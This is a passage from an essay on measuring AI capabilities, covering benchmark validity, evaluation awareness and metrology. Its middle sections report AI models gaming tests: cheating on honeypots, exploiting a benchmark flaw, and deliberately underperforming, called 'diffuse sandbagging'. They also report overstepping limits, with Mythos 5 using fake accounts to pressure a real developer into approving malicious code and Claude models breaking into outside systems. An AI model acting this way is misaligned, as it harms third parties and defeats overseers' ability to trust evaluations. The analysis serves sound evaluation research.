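All four results can be correct, because "real work" can refer to several different quantities. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect the most capable models to be most valuable, while Epoch AI chose work that its own staff do. Even for the same outputs, the count of acceptable tasks and the share of criteria met can lead to different conclusions. An employer who wants finished work would have found the two models equally incapable of producing it, but one who plans to have a person correct the output would have preferred Fable 5.2.

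The 17-point gap is also compatible with an index that predicts real work well in general. Suppose that each index point adds two points to a model's work score on average, and that everything else adds variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among models whose index values have a standard deviation of 15, the index and the work score would correlate at 0.95. But the work scores of two models with the same index value would differ by 17 points or more about 23% of the time. The index could separate strong models from weak ones but be nearly useless for choosing between the leaders.

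An overall tie can also hide differences in separate scores. For the previous pair of models, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall index values of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On the software engineering index, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

A dozen or so tasks are too few for firm conclusions about an employer's work as a whole. With 11 tasks, as in the October round, an average gap of 17 points is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the gaps on individual tasks is below about 25 points. If one model fails completely on a few tasks, the standard deviation could be higher than that.

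Epoch AI also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If all tasks counted equally, including that task with full marks would have raised Fable 5.1's score from 65% to about 68%. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for finding weaknesses, but the average score no longer describes the work as a whole, and changes in it over time understate progress.

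### Paid projects and private code

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Its 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, include 3D modeling, architecture, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses the automation rate as its main measure. This is the share of projects on which human evaluators rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's, judging whether each result would be acceptable to a client.

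The best agent's automation rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months, according to The Decoder. Claude Fable 5 set the record, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5 completed about two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5, although the two models were only 0.9 points apart on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The two tests measure different enough skills that these results do not contradict each other, but a client who relied on Terminal-Bench would have expected the models to be about equally useful.

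In programming, the closest equivalent to a paying client is a maintainer, who decides whether a change goes into a project. A test suite checks whether the program behaves correctly in the cases someone thought to test. A maintainer may reject a change that passes the tests if it ignores the project's conventions, duplicates existing code or will be hard to modify later. A model's success rate on SWE-bench is therefore only an upper limit on the share of its changes that maintainers would accept, provided that its tests reject no changes a maintainer would accept.

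Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that comes closer to these conditions. The company licensed private code from businesses, so agents cannot find the solutions on the public internet and have to work out each business's own rules, such as those for billing or taxes. Fable 5.1, working in Claude Code, had the highest listed score, 38.8%.

This is far below the best scores on public programming benchmarks, but the difference does not measure how much those benchmarks overstate ability, because the private tasks may be harder. There are also only ten private tasks. The eight combinations of model and scaffold made 640 attempts, which is eight per task for each combination if they were evenly spread. As an estimate of performance on similar tasks, the leading score would then have a standard error between 5 and 15 points, depending on how much the tasks differ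 in difficulty.

### Different conditions in testing and use

Safeguards can make a model less useful in practice than its test score suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA-Diamond, the second-best result, when the testing company Vals AI used a fallback that passed refused requests to Opus 4.8. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. The average over Vals AI's whole index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a company working in scientific fields that the safeguards flag would have learned almost nothing about this drop from the overall score.

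Evaluators often test a model's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards in place, because they want to know what it could do if someone got around them. Those scores do not predict how often ordinary users will obtain dangerous help.

A score can also understate what a model will achieve. Epoch AI points out that testing before release cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities if the model improves through repeated attempts at a task. So far, models have shown little or no such learning in EBR-bench, in which they repeatedly play a long strategy board game. If a later model does learn this way, its average score over independent attempts will underestimate how well it performs when it can keep its notes between attempts.

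### When the test changes the behavior

A cold thermometer in a small cup of hot water cools the water and so changes the temperature it measures. A test can affect an AI model in a similar way if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently because of it. In Meredith's notation, with test and use as the two groups, invariance requires

F(X | ability, test) = F(X | ability, use)

Evaluation awareness alone does not violate this equation, because a model may recognize every test and still act as it would otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its models are aware of a test without estimating how much that awareness changes their behavior, or in which direction.

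Evaluators can look for test awareness in a model's words or in its internal activity. Mentions of testing are easy to count, but a model can write that a task looks like a test and then continue as before, or recognize a test without mentioning it. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic therefore used an automated investigator to examine the model's internal states and a judge model to rate each transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant the investigator had linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

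The increase is evidence that awareness more often plays some part in the model's decisions, but it doesn't establish how the model would have acted without that awareness. Awareness may have led to a more careful answer, a less careful one or a trivial difference in approach, and the judge could have mistaken a thought that accompanied a decision for its cause. These transcripts come from behavioral audits, so the 43% can't be applied to capability benchmarks.

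To measure the effect, an evaluator has to change what the model believes about the situation while keeping the task the same. peralice (2026) tried this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* with a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The table shows how often each model cheated.

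| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence cut Fable 5.2's odds of cheating about sevenfold and hardly affected Fable 5.1. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Because the sentence mentions that the benchmark measures behavior, it may also have prompted the model to behave well.

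Fable 5.2 also cheated very little in most of peralice's other honeypots, but it exploited a flaw in a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its honesty in obvious traps did not carry over even to an ordinary benchmark task.

These experiments measured cheating, but the same effect can distort capability scores. Suppose a shortcut always passes the grader, and the model solves 40% of tasks without it. The model would score 60% if it took the shortcut 34% of the time, but 44% if it took it 7% of the time. A single sentence in the prompt would then change the score by 16 points without changing the model's ability.

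### A dispute over why newer models behaved better

Evaluators have disagreed about awareness in a serious case. In a security exercise, the UK AI Security Institute had Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

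According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both Anthropic and the institute found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from the models recognizing the test. Repeating the test could not show which explanation is right, because both predict good behavior in the test and differ in what they predict for real use.

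A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A model that believed the prompt had reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. Believing that it is being tested may therefore make a model more careful in some cases and more reckless in others.

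### Matched test and use conditions

A stronger experiment would start with real requests that users have agreed to share. The evaluator could run each request twice, once in its original form and once rewritten to look like a benchmark item. Both versions should contain the same information and come with the same tools, safeguards and time limits. The graders should not know which version produced an answer. Since any change of wording can shift a score, the evaluator also needs a third version that is changed just as much but does not suggest a test.

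Such an experiment needs about 630 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, if the model passes one version and fails the other on 20% of tasks. An equivalence test to show that the difference is smaller than five points needs about 690 tasks, even if the true difference is zero.

Finding no difference may be weak evidence even with enough tasks, because the model may see through the disguise. Let q be the share of tasks that the model treats as a test. If awareness changes the pass rate by the same amount on every task, then

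observed difference = (q in the test version − q in the use version) × effect of awareness

If the model treats 90% of the test versions and 70% of the supposed real requests as tests, a true effect of 20 points appears as a difference of 4 points. If it treats everything as a test, the observed difference is zero, however large the true effect. Peralice's honeypot has this weakness because it was obviously artificial with or without the added sentence. The model's cheating rate in real use could be higher than the 34% it showed without that sentence.

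Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. A model might work harder on programming tests and hold back on tests of dangerous skills, leaving its average unchanged. The evaluator should therefore report the difference between tests and real use separately for each kind of task, which requires still more data. An effect absent from ordinary requests may still appear in dangerous ones, and evaluators can hardly collect a large sample of those from real use.

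### Deliberate underperformance

For capability scores, the most worrying kind of awareness leads a model to perform below its ability on purpose. A model might do this if its instructions or training gave it a reason to score low, for example if a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining. Suppose a model can complete 70% of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately fails half of the ones it can complete. It would score 35%, and a safety team that adds safeguards at 50% would not add them.

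Rerunning a test does not expose a model that holds back consistently, because its score will be highly repeatable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that statistical checks on the pattern of answers help most when a model holds back selectively. A high score is good evidence of ability once the evaluator has ruled out luck, cheating and leaked answers. If the score is low, the model may lack the ability, the scaffold or host may be faulty, or the model may not have tried.

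One of the threats Anthropic considers in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is "diffuse sandbagging", which is underperformance spread over many tasks so that no single failure stands out. Anthropic concludes that catastrophic harm from it is likely to be mitigated, but lists as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was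 a low risk of catastrophic harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their view mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training, so their conclusion is only as strong as the evidence for those limits. Everyday use provides some of this evidence, since Anthropic's engineers would soon notice if a model that programmed badly in tests programmed well for them. It provides much less evidence about skills that ordinary work doesn't require, such as sabotaging a project without being noticed. To assess those skills, evaluators have to rely largely on tests that the model may recognize as tests.

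## Can an AI capability be measured as a physical quantity is?

A voltmeter, like a test that a model recognizes, can change what it measures. JCGM gives the example of a battery whose voltage drops when someone connects the meter. An engineer can correct for the drop. If the battery's internal resistance is r, the meter's is R and the meter shows V, the undisturbed voltage is

V × (1 + r/R)

With r = 10 ohms and R = 990 ohms, a reading of 1.485 volts means the battery's voltage is 1.5 volts when nothing is connected to it. This correction works because circuit theory relates the reading to the battery's voltage, and because engineers can measure both resistances. No comparable formula converts a model's score on a test it recognized into the score it would have had if it had not recognized the test. AI evaluation has few such theories, and researchers disagree about how much it needs them.

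### What supports a physical measurement

According to JCGM's entry *measurement*, measuring requires a description of the quantity, a procedure and a calibrated measuring system. For a mercury thermometer in a water bath, the quantity is the temperature of the water, and the procedure is based on the theory that mercury expands as it warms.

Calibration has two steps. Suppose the thermometer shows 0.3 in a bath that a better instrument puts at 0 °C, and 100.7 in one at 100 °C. In the first step, the user works out the relation between readings and known temperatures. If mercury expands evenly, it is

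temperature = (reading − 0.3)/1.004

In the second step, the user applies the relation to new readings, so 50.5 becomes 50.0 °C.

The better instrument needs calibrating too. Under JCGM's entry *metrological traceability*, a result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. The reference can be the definition of a unit or, as Theodorsson (2022) notes in *What metrological traceability is and what it is not*, the certified value of a reference material. Each calibration adds uncertainty, and metrologists list the sources of uncertainty in an uncertainty budget. If the standard contributes 0.03 °C and reading the scale contributes 0.04 °C, and the errors are independent, the total is √(0.03² + 0.04²), or 0.05 °C. JCGM warns that traceability does not rule out mistakes or guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose.

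With these supports, a laboratory using a mercury thermometer and another using an electrical sensor can expect to measure the same temperature within the stated uncertainty, because each instrument has a known relation to the same reference.

### Which comparisons survive a change of scale

On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, water at 60 °C is only 10% hotter than water at 30 °C. The Celsius figures differ by a factor of two, but that ratio is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by the changes they can undergo without losing information. The table follows the account of his work in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, and its AI examples come from Perrier (2025), *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*.

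| Scale | Changes that preserve its information | Comparisons that keep their meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabeling | Same or different | Type of architecture |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Also more or less | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Also ratios of differences | Ability score from item response theory |
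| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Also ratios of values | Training time, energy use |

A pass rate is the number of tasks passed divided by the number attempted, so it needs no rescaling as a description of test results. As an indicator of ability, it may only rank models, without showing how far apart they are. Suppose one developer's two models score 20% and 95%, and another's both score 60%. The second developer has the higher average, 60% against 57.5%. Converting the scores to log-odds keeps the models in the same order, but the first developer then has the higher average, 0.78 against 0.41. If the scores are treated as only ordinal, they therefore cannot establish which developer's models are more able on average.

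Like the Celsius scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index is set by two fixed points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-6 Astra scores 166, which is 11% above GPT-5. If Epoch AI had put the fixed points at 0 and 100 instead, GPT-6 Astra would score 180, or 80% above GPT-5. Neither percentage is meaningful, because both depend on the values chosen for the fixed points. On both versions, however, the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is 0.8 times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

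Even this ratio of steps depends on the choice of curve. In the two-parameter model of item response theory, a statistician can replace ability θ with x = exp(θ) and difficulty b with d = exp(b). The chance of passing an item is then

P = xᵃ/(xᵃ + dᵃ)

Replacing θ with x = e^θ, and rewriting the model's formula to match, leaves every prediction the same, so no test result can favor one scale over the other. Three models at θ = 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced, but their x values of 1, 2.7 and 7.4 are not. On either scale, each model's odds of success on an item with a = 1 are 2.7 times those of the model before it. Thermodynamics gives physicists a reason to prefer the Kelvin scale, but AI researchers have no theory of ability that would single out θ or x.

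### Where AI evaluation lacks these supports

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities drafted around a conference with more than 100 participants, describes measurements of AI risk as generally lacking standardization, repeatability and precision. The first difficulty is defining the measurand, the quantity to be measured. In *Framing Issues of Measurement in AI* (2026), the metrologist Luca Mari divides AI systems into three classes. For a spam filter, the measurand is well defined because each message has a known label. For a translation system, competent judges may disagree about what counts as good. Mari considers the problem unsolved for chatbots, whose answers also have to fit the conversation so far. Programming tests with automatic graders avoid some of this difficulty, as long as nobody treats the pass rate as a measurement of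 something broader.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the lack of theory with a cup of tea. Someone who knows nothing about thermal expansion tries to measure the tea's temperature by dipping eight objects into it, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a hand. Five react, so the tester records the temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would generally get a higher score. But if the tester replaced two of the unresponsive objects with more sensitive ones, the score would rise to 87.5% even though the tea hadn't changed. An average score on a mathematics benchmark depends on the choice of problems in the same way.

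It is also unclear which object the score describes. Voudouris and colleagues compare a model behind safety filters to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, but the glass and box together are less fragile. An evaluator can measure the model alone or with its filters, and a safety team may need both measurements, since a hard enough shake can still break the glass in its box. The object being measured can even include people. The result of an uplift study, which tests how much an AI system helps people with a dangerous task, depends on the participants' skills, motivation and teamwork as well as on the AI system.

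Reference objects are scarce too. Any laboratory can prepare a bath of melting ice, but outsiders can run Claude 3.5 Sonnet only for as long as Anthropic allows. Perrier also points out that traditional measurement assumes the object stays fairly stable while someone measures it, whereas a model behind a commercial service can change while keeping the same name.

An evaluator can still draw up an uncertainty budget. Suppose reruns contribute 0.5 points, differences between laboratories that follow the same instructions contribute 0.9, and the grader contributes 1.0. The total is √(0.25 + 0.81 + 1.00), or 1.4 points. If the instructions leave the scaffold open, and scores vary across the scaffolds in common use with a standard deviation of 5 points, the total rises to 5.2. ISO/IEC's draft vocabulary uses the term "definitional measurement uncertainty" for uncertainty that comes from a vague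 definition of the measurand. Specifying one scaffold removes the uncertainty from the choice of scaffold, but only because the score then describes the model in that scaffold.

Because of this uncertainty, a safety team that must act before a model's true score reaches 50% has to act at a lower measured score. With a margin of two standard errors, that score is about 47% in the first case and 40% in the second. Song and colleagues expect better metrology to reduce the need for large safety margins.

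### What software makes easier

In other ways, AI models are unusually easy to measure. A model with fixed weights that starts each attempt with an empty context doesn't get tired or remember the questions from an earlier attempt, as a person retaking a test might. An evaluator with access to the weights can test exact copies in parallel, and can easily change one condition at a time, such as by running the same weights with and without a tool or at two sampling temperatures.

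With enough copies of a model, an evaluator can observe quantities that psychometricians have to infer, such as the chance of passing a single item. A person cannot make 400 fresh attempts at the same item. If a model does so with an even chance of success each time, its measured pass rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

Repeated attempts let researchers test whether items measure a single ability using just two systems. Suppose system 1 passes item A in 50% of attempts and item B in 80%, while system 2 passes A in 80% and B in 50%. If both items reflected one ability, in the same way for both systems, the more able system would do better on both. If each system attempts each item 400 times, the standard error of each 30-point difference is about 3 points, so chance cannot explain the reversal. Either the items require different abilities or at least one of them favors one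 of the systems. With people, researchers could reach such a conclusion only for groups.

However, copies of a model provide more runs without adding more kinds of system. A million runs of one model can't show whether an item works the same way for another developer's models. They also can't supply a missing definition. The tea tester could repeat the eight dips in a thousand identical cups and get a very precise 62.5% without having defined what that figure measures.

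### Four accounts of what a score can measure

AI evaluation lacks some of the supports that physical measurement has, but AI systems are convenient to measure. Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this, and their four main accounts differ on what must stay the same for a comparison to be sound.

| Account | What must stay the same | What it would then support |
|---|---|---|
| Layered measurement theory | The order of the systems, without cycles, and the truth of each claim under permitted changes of scale | The comparisons that the scale type allows |
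| Capabilities as dispositions | The effect of each task demand, across all tasks that share it | Predictions for untested levels of difficulty |
| Latent variables | The difficulty and discrimination of each item, for all groups of systems | Differences in ability |
| Rankings only | The order of the systems on new questions | A choice among those systems |

Perrier's proposed theory has five layers: hardware, system software, the model, its behavior on tasks, and effects that emerge in a wider setting, such as cooperation between AI systems. Engineers can already measure the power use of hardware in watts, with full traceability. Perrier expects methods closer to psychometrics at the upper layers. Anyone who states a measurement would have to declare the objects measured, the numbers used, the rule that assigns numbers to objects, and the changes of scale that preserve the meaning.

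A rule for assigning capability scores has to preserve real relations between the systems, and sometimes no rule can. Suppose "more capable" means "better on most tasks", and three models rank as follows on three tasks.

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on two tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No three numbers can represent this, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. Averaging the scores would break the cycle, but someone would have to decide how much a win on one task counts against a loss on another. Perrier acknowledges that a single scale of capability may not exist. The required declarations would expose many unsupported claims, but Perrier's paper is an outline and does not yet measure any capability this way.

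For Voudouris and colleagues, a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. It concerns what a system would do under conditions that may never occur. To measure it, researchers first define the system, then propose which features of a task make it hard, measure those features without looking at any system's results, and finally vary them and record how often the system succeeds. The result is a function,

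p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behavior, such as a correct answer, π stands for the features of the task and situation, and θ for the properties of the system.

For arithmetic, π might include the number of steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, independently. On ten-step problems they score 90% and 82%. The first model's success rate falls to 50% at 69 steps and the second's at 34, so the first can handle about twice as many steps. That ratio is meaningful, and the step is a unit that does not depend on any list of questions or on any other model. The same calculation also predicts success rates on problems longer than any in the test. These predictions fail if the pattern changes, for example because the model starts checking its work or runs out of tokens.

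Voudouris and colleagues propose using such predictions for dangerous tasks, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. This requires harmless tasks that share the relevant features with dangerous ones, and they call finding those features the main scientific challenge. For most capabilities, nobody yet knows what makes a task hard for a language model. The features may also differ between models. If one system fails on long numbers and another fails on long chains of steps, their response functions will cross, and neither will be better at every arithmetic task.

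The account also separates capabilities, which vary with the demands of a task, from propensities, which vary with incentives. If an AI system fails a test deliberately, the failure reflects a propensity, but an evaluator who varies only the task's difficulty would mistake it for a lack of capability.

In the latent-variable account, a benchmark score is only an instrument's indication, like the height of a mercury column. The measurement is the ability a statistical model infers from the score. Perrier includes this approach in the layered theory, assumes that stable latent attributes exist, and treats consistent, predictive results as evidence for them. The account requires measurement invariance in Meredith's sense.

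Voudouris and colleagues object that when researchers infer difficulty from results alone, a hard item is just one that many systems failed, and two such items may be hard for different reasons. They also object that adding other systems to the analysis can shift a system's estimated ability even though its capability has not changed.

The second objection is weaker in principle than in practice. Once researchers have estimated the items' difficulties, they can hold them fixed and place new systems on the scale without moving the old ones. That works only if the difficulties are the same for the new systems, and on MMLU they had changed noticeably between early and recent models. The first objection has a partial remedy that Voudouris and colleagues themselves mention, the linear logistic test model. It builds an item's difficulty from features that researchers measure in advance:

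difficulty = (weight 1 × amount of feature 1) + (weight 2 × amount of feature 2) + …

If the weights are the same for all systems, this is a latent-variable model that also meets much of what the dispositional account demands.

Under the fourth account, a benchmark only has to rank systems, without measuring their ability. Voudouris and colleagues criticize this practice but accept that benchmarks began as a way to rank systems on certain tasks and remain useful for narrow engineering purposes. A ranking needs no unit and can stay the same even if all scores fall on a new test set. The evidence from rebuilt and translated tests is fairly favorable to this account, except near the top of the ranking.

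Ranking models by test score still requires assuming that higher-scoring models are more capable, but a weaker model can come first if its training data resembled the test. A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough or the worst is safe. For example, a dangerous model that falls from first place to second when a stronger competitor is added remains just as dangerous.

### The example of hardness

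Defenders of benchmarks can point out that some established physical quantities also lack a unit. JCGM's entry *ordinal quantity* lists Rockwell C hardness and the octane number of fuel, along with subjective levels of pain. A conventional procedure defines each, and differences and ratios between their values have no physical meaning. ISO/IEC's editors considered whether such properties should still count as quantities, and their draft kept the position that they can be measured.

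Hardness is the more instructive case because it has an established system of calibration. In *Traceability of Industrial Rockwell, Brinell, Vickers and Knoop Hardness Measurements*, Low, Germak and Herrmann (2010) write that hardness is not a fundamental property of a material and that laboratories can measure it only by following a defined test. In the Rockwell test, a machine presses a hard tip into the metal with two levels of force and measures how deep it goes. The speed and duration of the press also affect the result. Manufacturers nevertheless use such tests to decide whether to accept deliveries and to control production, so suppliers and customers need to get similar values.

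A laboratory can check its hardness-testing machine against SI units by measuring the force it applies, the accuracy of its depth gauge, and so on. Or it can test a reference block, a piece of metal whose hardness a higher-level laboratory has already determined, and see whether the machine gives the right value.

Both methods have counterparts in AI evaluation. Checking components means confirming the weights, prompt, sampling settings, token limit and memory limit. This is easier than for a hardness machine because a copied file is identical to the original. An open model with fixed weights and a published score on a given test can serve as the reference block. A laboratory that gets a different score has a fault somewhere in its setup. Three government institutes in effect used Llama-3.1 405B this way, though without a certified value, when they traced their disagreement on GSM8K to token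 limits and answer extraction.

Low and colleagues describe two weaknesses of reference blocks that also apply to AI evaluations. First, errors can cancel out, so a laboratory that cuts off long answers but grades too leniently may still match the published score. Second, a machine that gives the right value for one material may give the wrong value for another. Similarly, an evaluation setup that works for a reference model with short answers may fail for a model that reasons at length. Low and colleagues therefore want calibration laboratories to check the machine's components frequently, as well as using reference blocks.

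Reference works disagree about what kind of scale hardness has. Low and colleagues treat all the conventional tests as ordinal, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* states that the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop methods allow ratio scales. The disagreement may be partly because these methods divide a force by an area. One value can be twice another, but that does not establish that the metal is twice as hard. Pass rates are ambiguous in the same way, since a model can solve twice as many tasks as another without having twice the ability.

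### What a procedure-defined score would permit

Unlike steel in a hardness test, an AI model can learn the test. If developers can obtain the tasks, their models may memorize the answers, so a lasting procedure has to specify how to produce new tasks rather than provide a fixed list. The ImageNet experiment showed that even carefully repeating the original procedure can produce a harder test. Evaluators could use reference models to correct for the difference in difficulty, because models with fixed weights learn nothing from being tested.

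The correction would follow the two steps of calibration. Suppose a reference model scores 70% on the old tasks and 62% on the new ones. In log-odds, the new tasks are harder by 0.85 − 0.49, or 0.36. If a new model scores 75% on the new tasks, or 1.10 in log-odds, adding 0.36 gives 1.46, so it would have scored 81% on the old ones.

This assumes that the change in difficulty is the same for both models. ISO/IEC's draft uses the term commutability for the corresponding property of reference materials, which have to respond to a change of procedure as ordinary samples do. For AI models, this is measurement invariance between the reference model and the model under test. Using several reference models from different developers would at least show whether the correction is the same size for each of them, but not whether a new kind of model responds as they do.

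A score defined this way would permit many practical comparisons. A laboratory could report that a system, in a named scaffold, passed 70% of tasks under version 1 of the procedure, with an uncertainty of 1.4 points, and a second laboratory could check the result. A buyer could write a minimum score into a contract, and a regulator could require safeguards for systems that reach a given score. Evaluators could track a product across releases, as long as they used the same version of the procedure. They could also report that one system passes ten more tasks in every hundred than another, which requires no theory of ability because it is a statement about tasks.

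The score would not show that one system is twice as capable as another, and it could not be compared with a score from a different procedure until someone had run both procedures on the same systems. On the strictest version of this view, operationalism, a capability is only the operations that measure it, so changing the scaffold produces a new capability instead of a better or worse measurement of the old one. There is then no question of whether the test is fair to two developers' models, but also no reason to expect the better-scoring model to do better elsewhere. A claim about other work needs separate evidence, such as results on paid projects. A minimum score for safety likewise needs evidence of what systems just above and below it can do.

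People also have to agree on a procedure. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and governments talk about AI evaluations as if they were technical standards, although standards normally come from a consensus of experts in the field. Many AI evaluations come instead from the companies that sell the systems. Choosing the tasks in a safety test involves deciding which harms matter, and Abdu and Jacobs warn that the language of standards hides those decisions.

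Metrologists took a long time to reach such a consensus even for hardness. They set up an international working group in 1999, after roughly a century of hardness testing, and by 2010 it had defined the parameters of only one scale, Rockwell C. By contrast, the leading score on the AI coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months.
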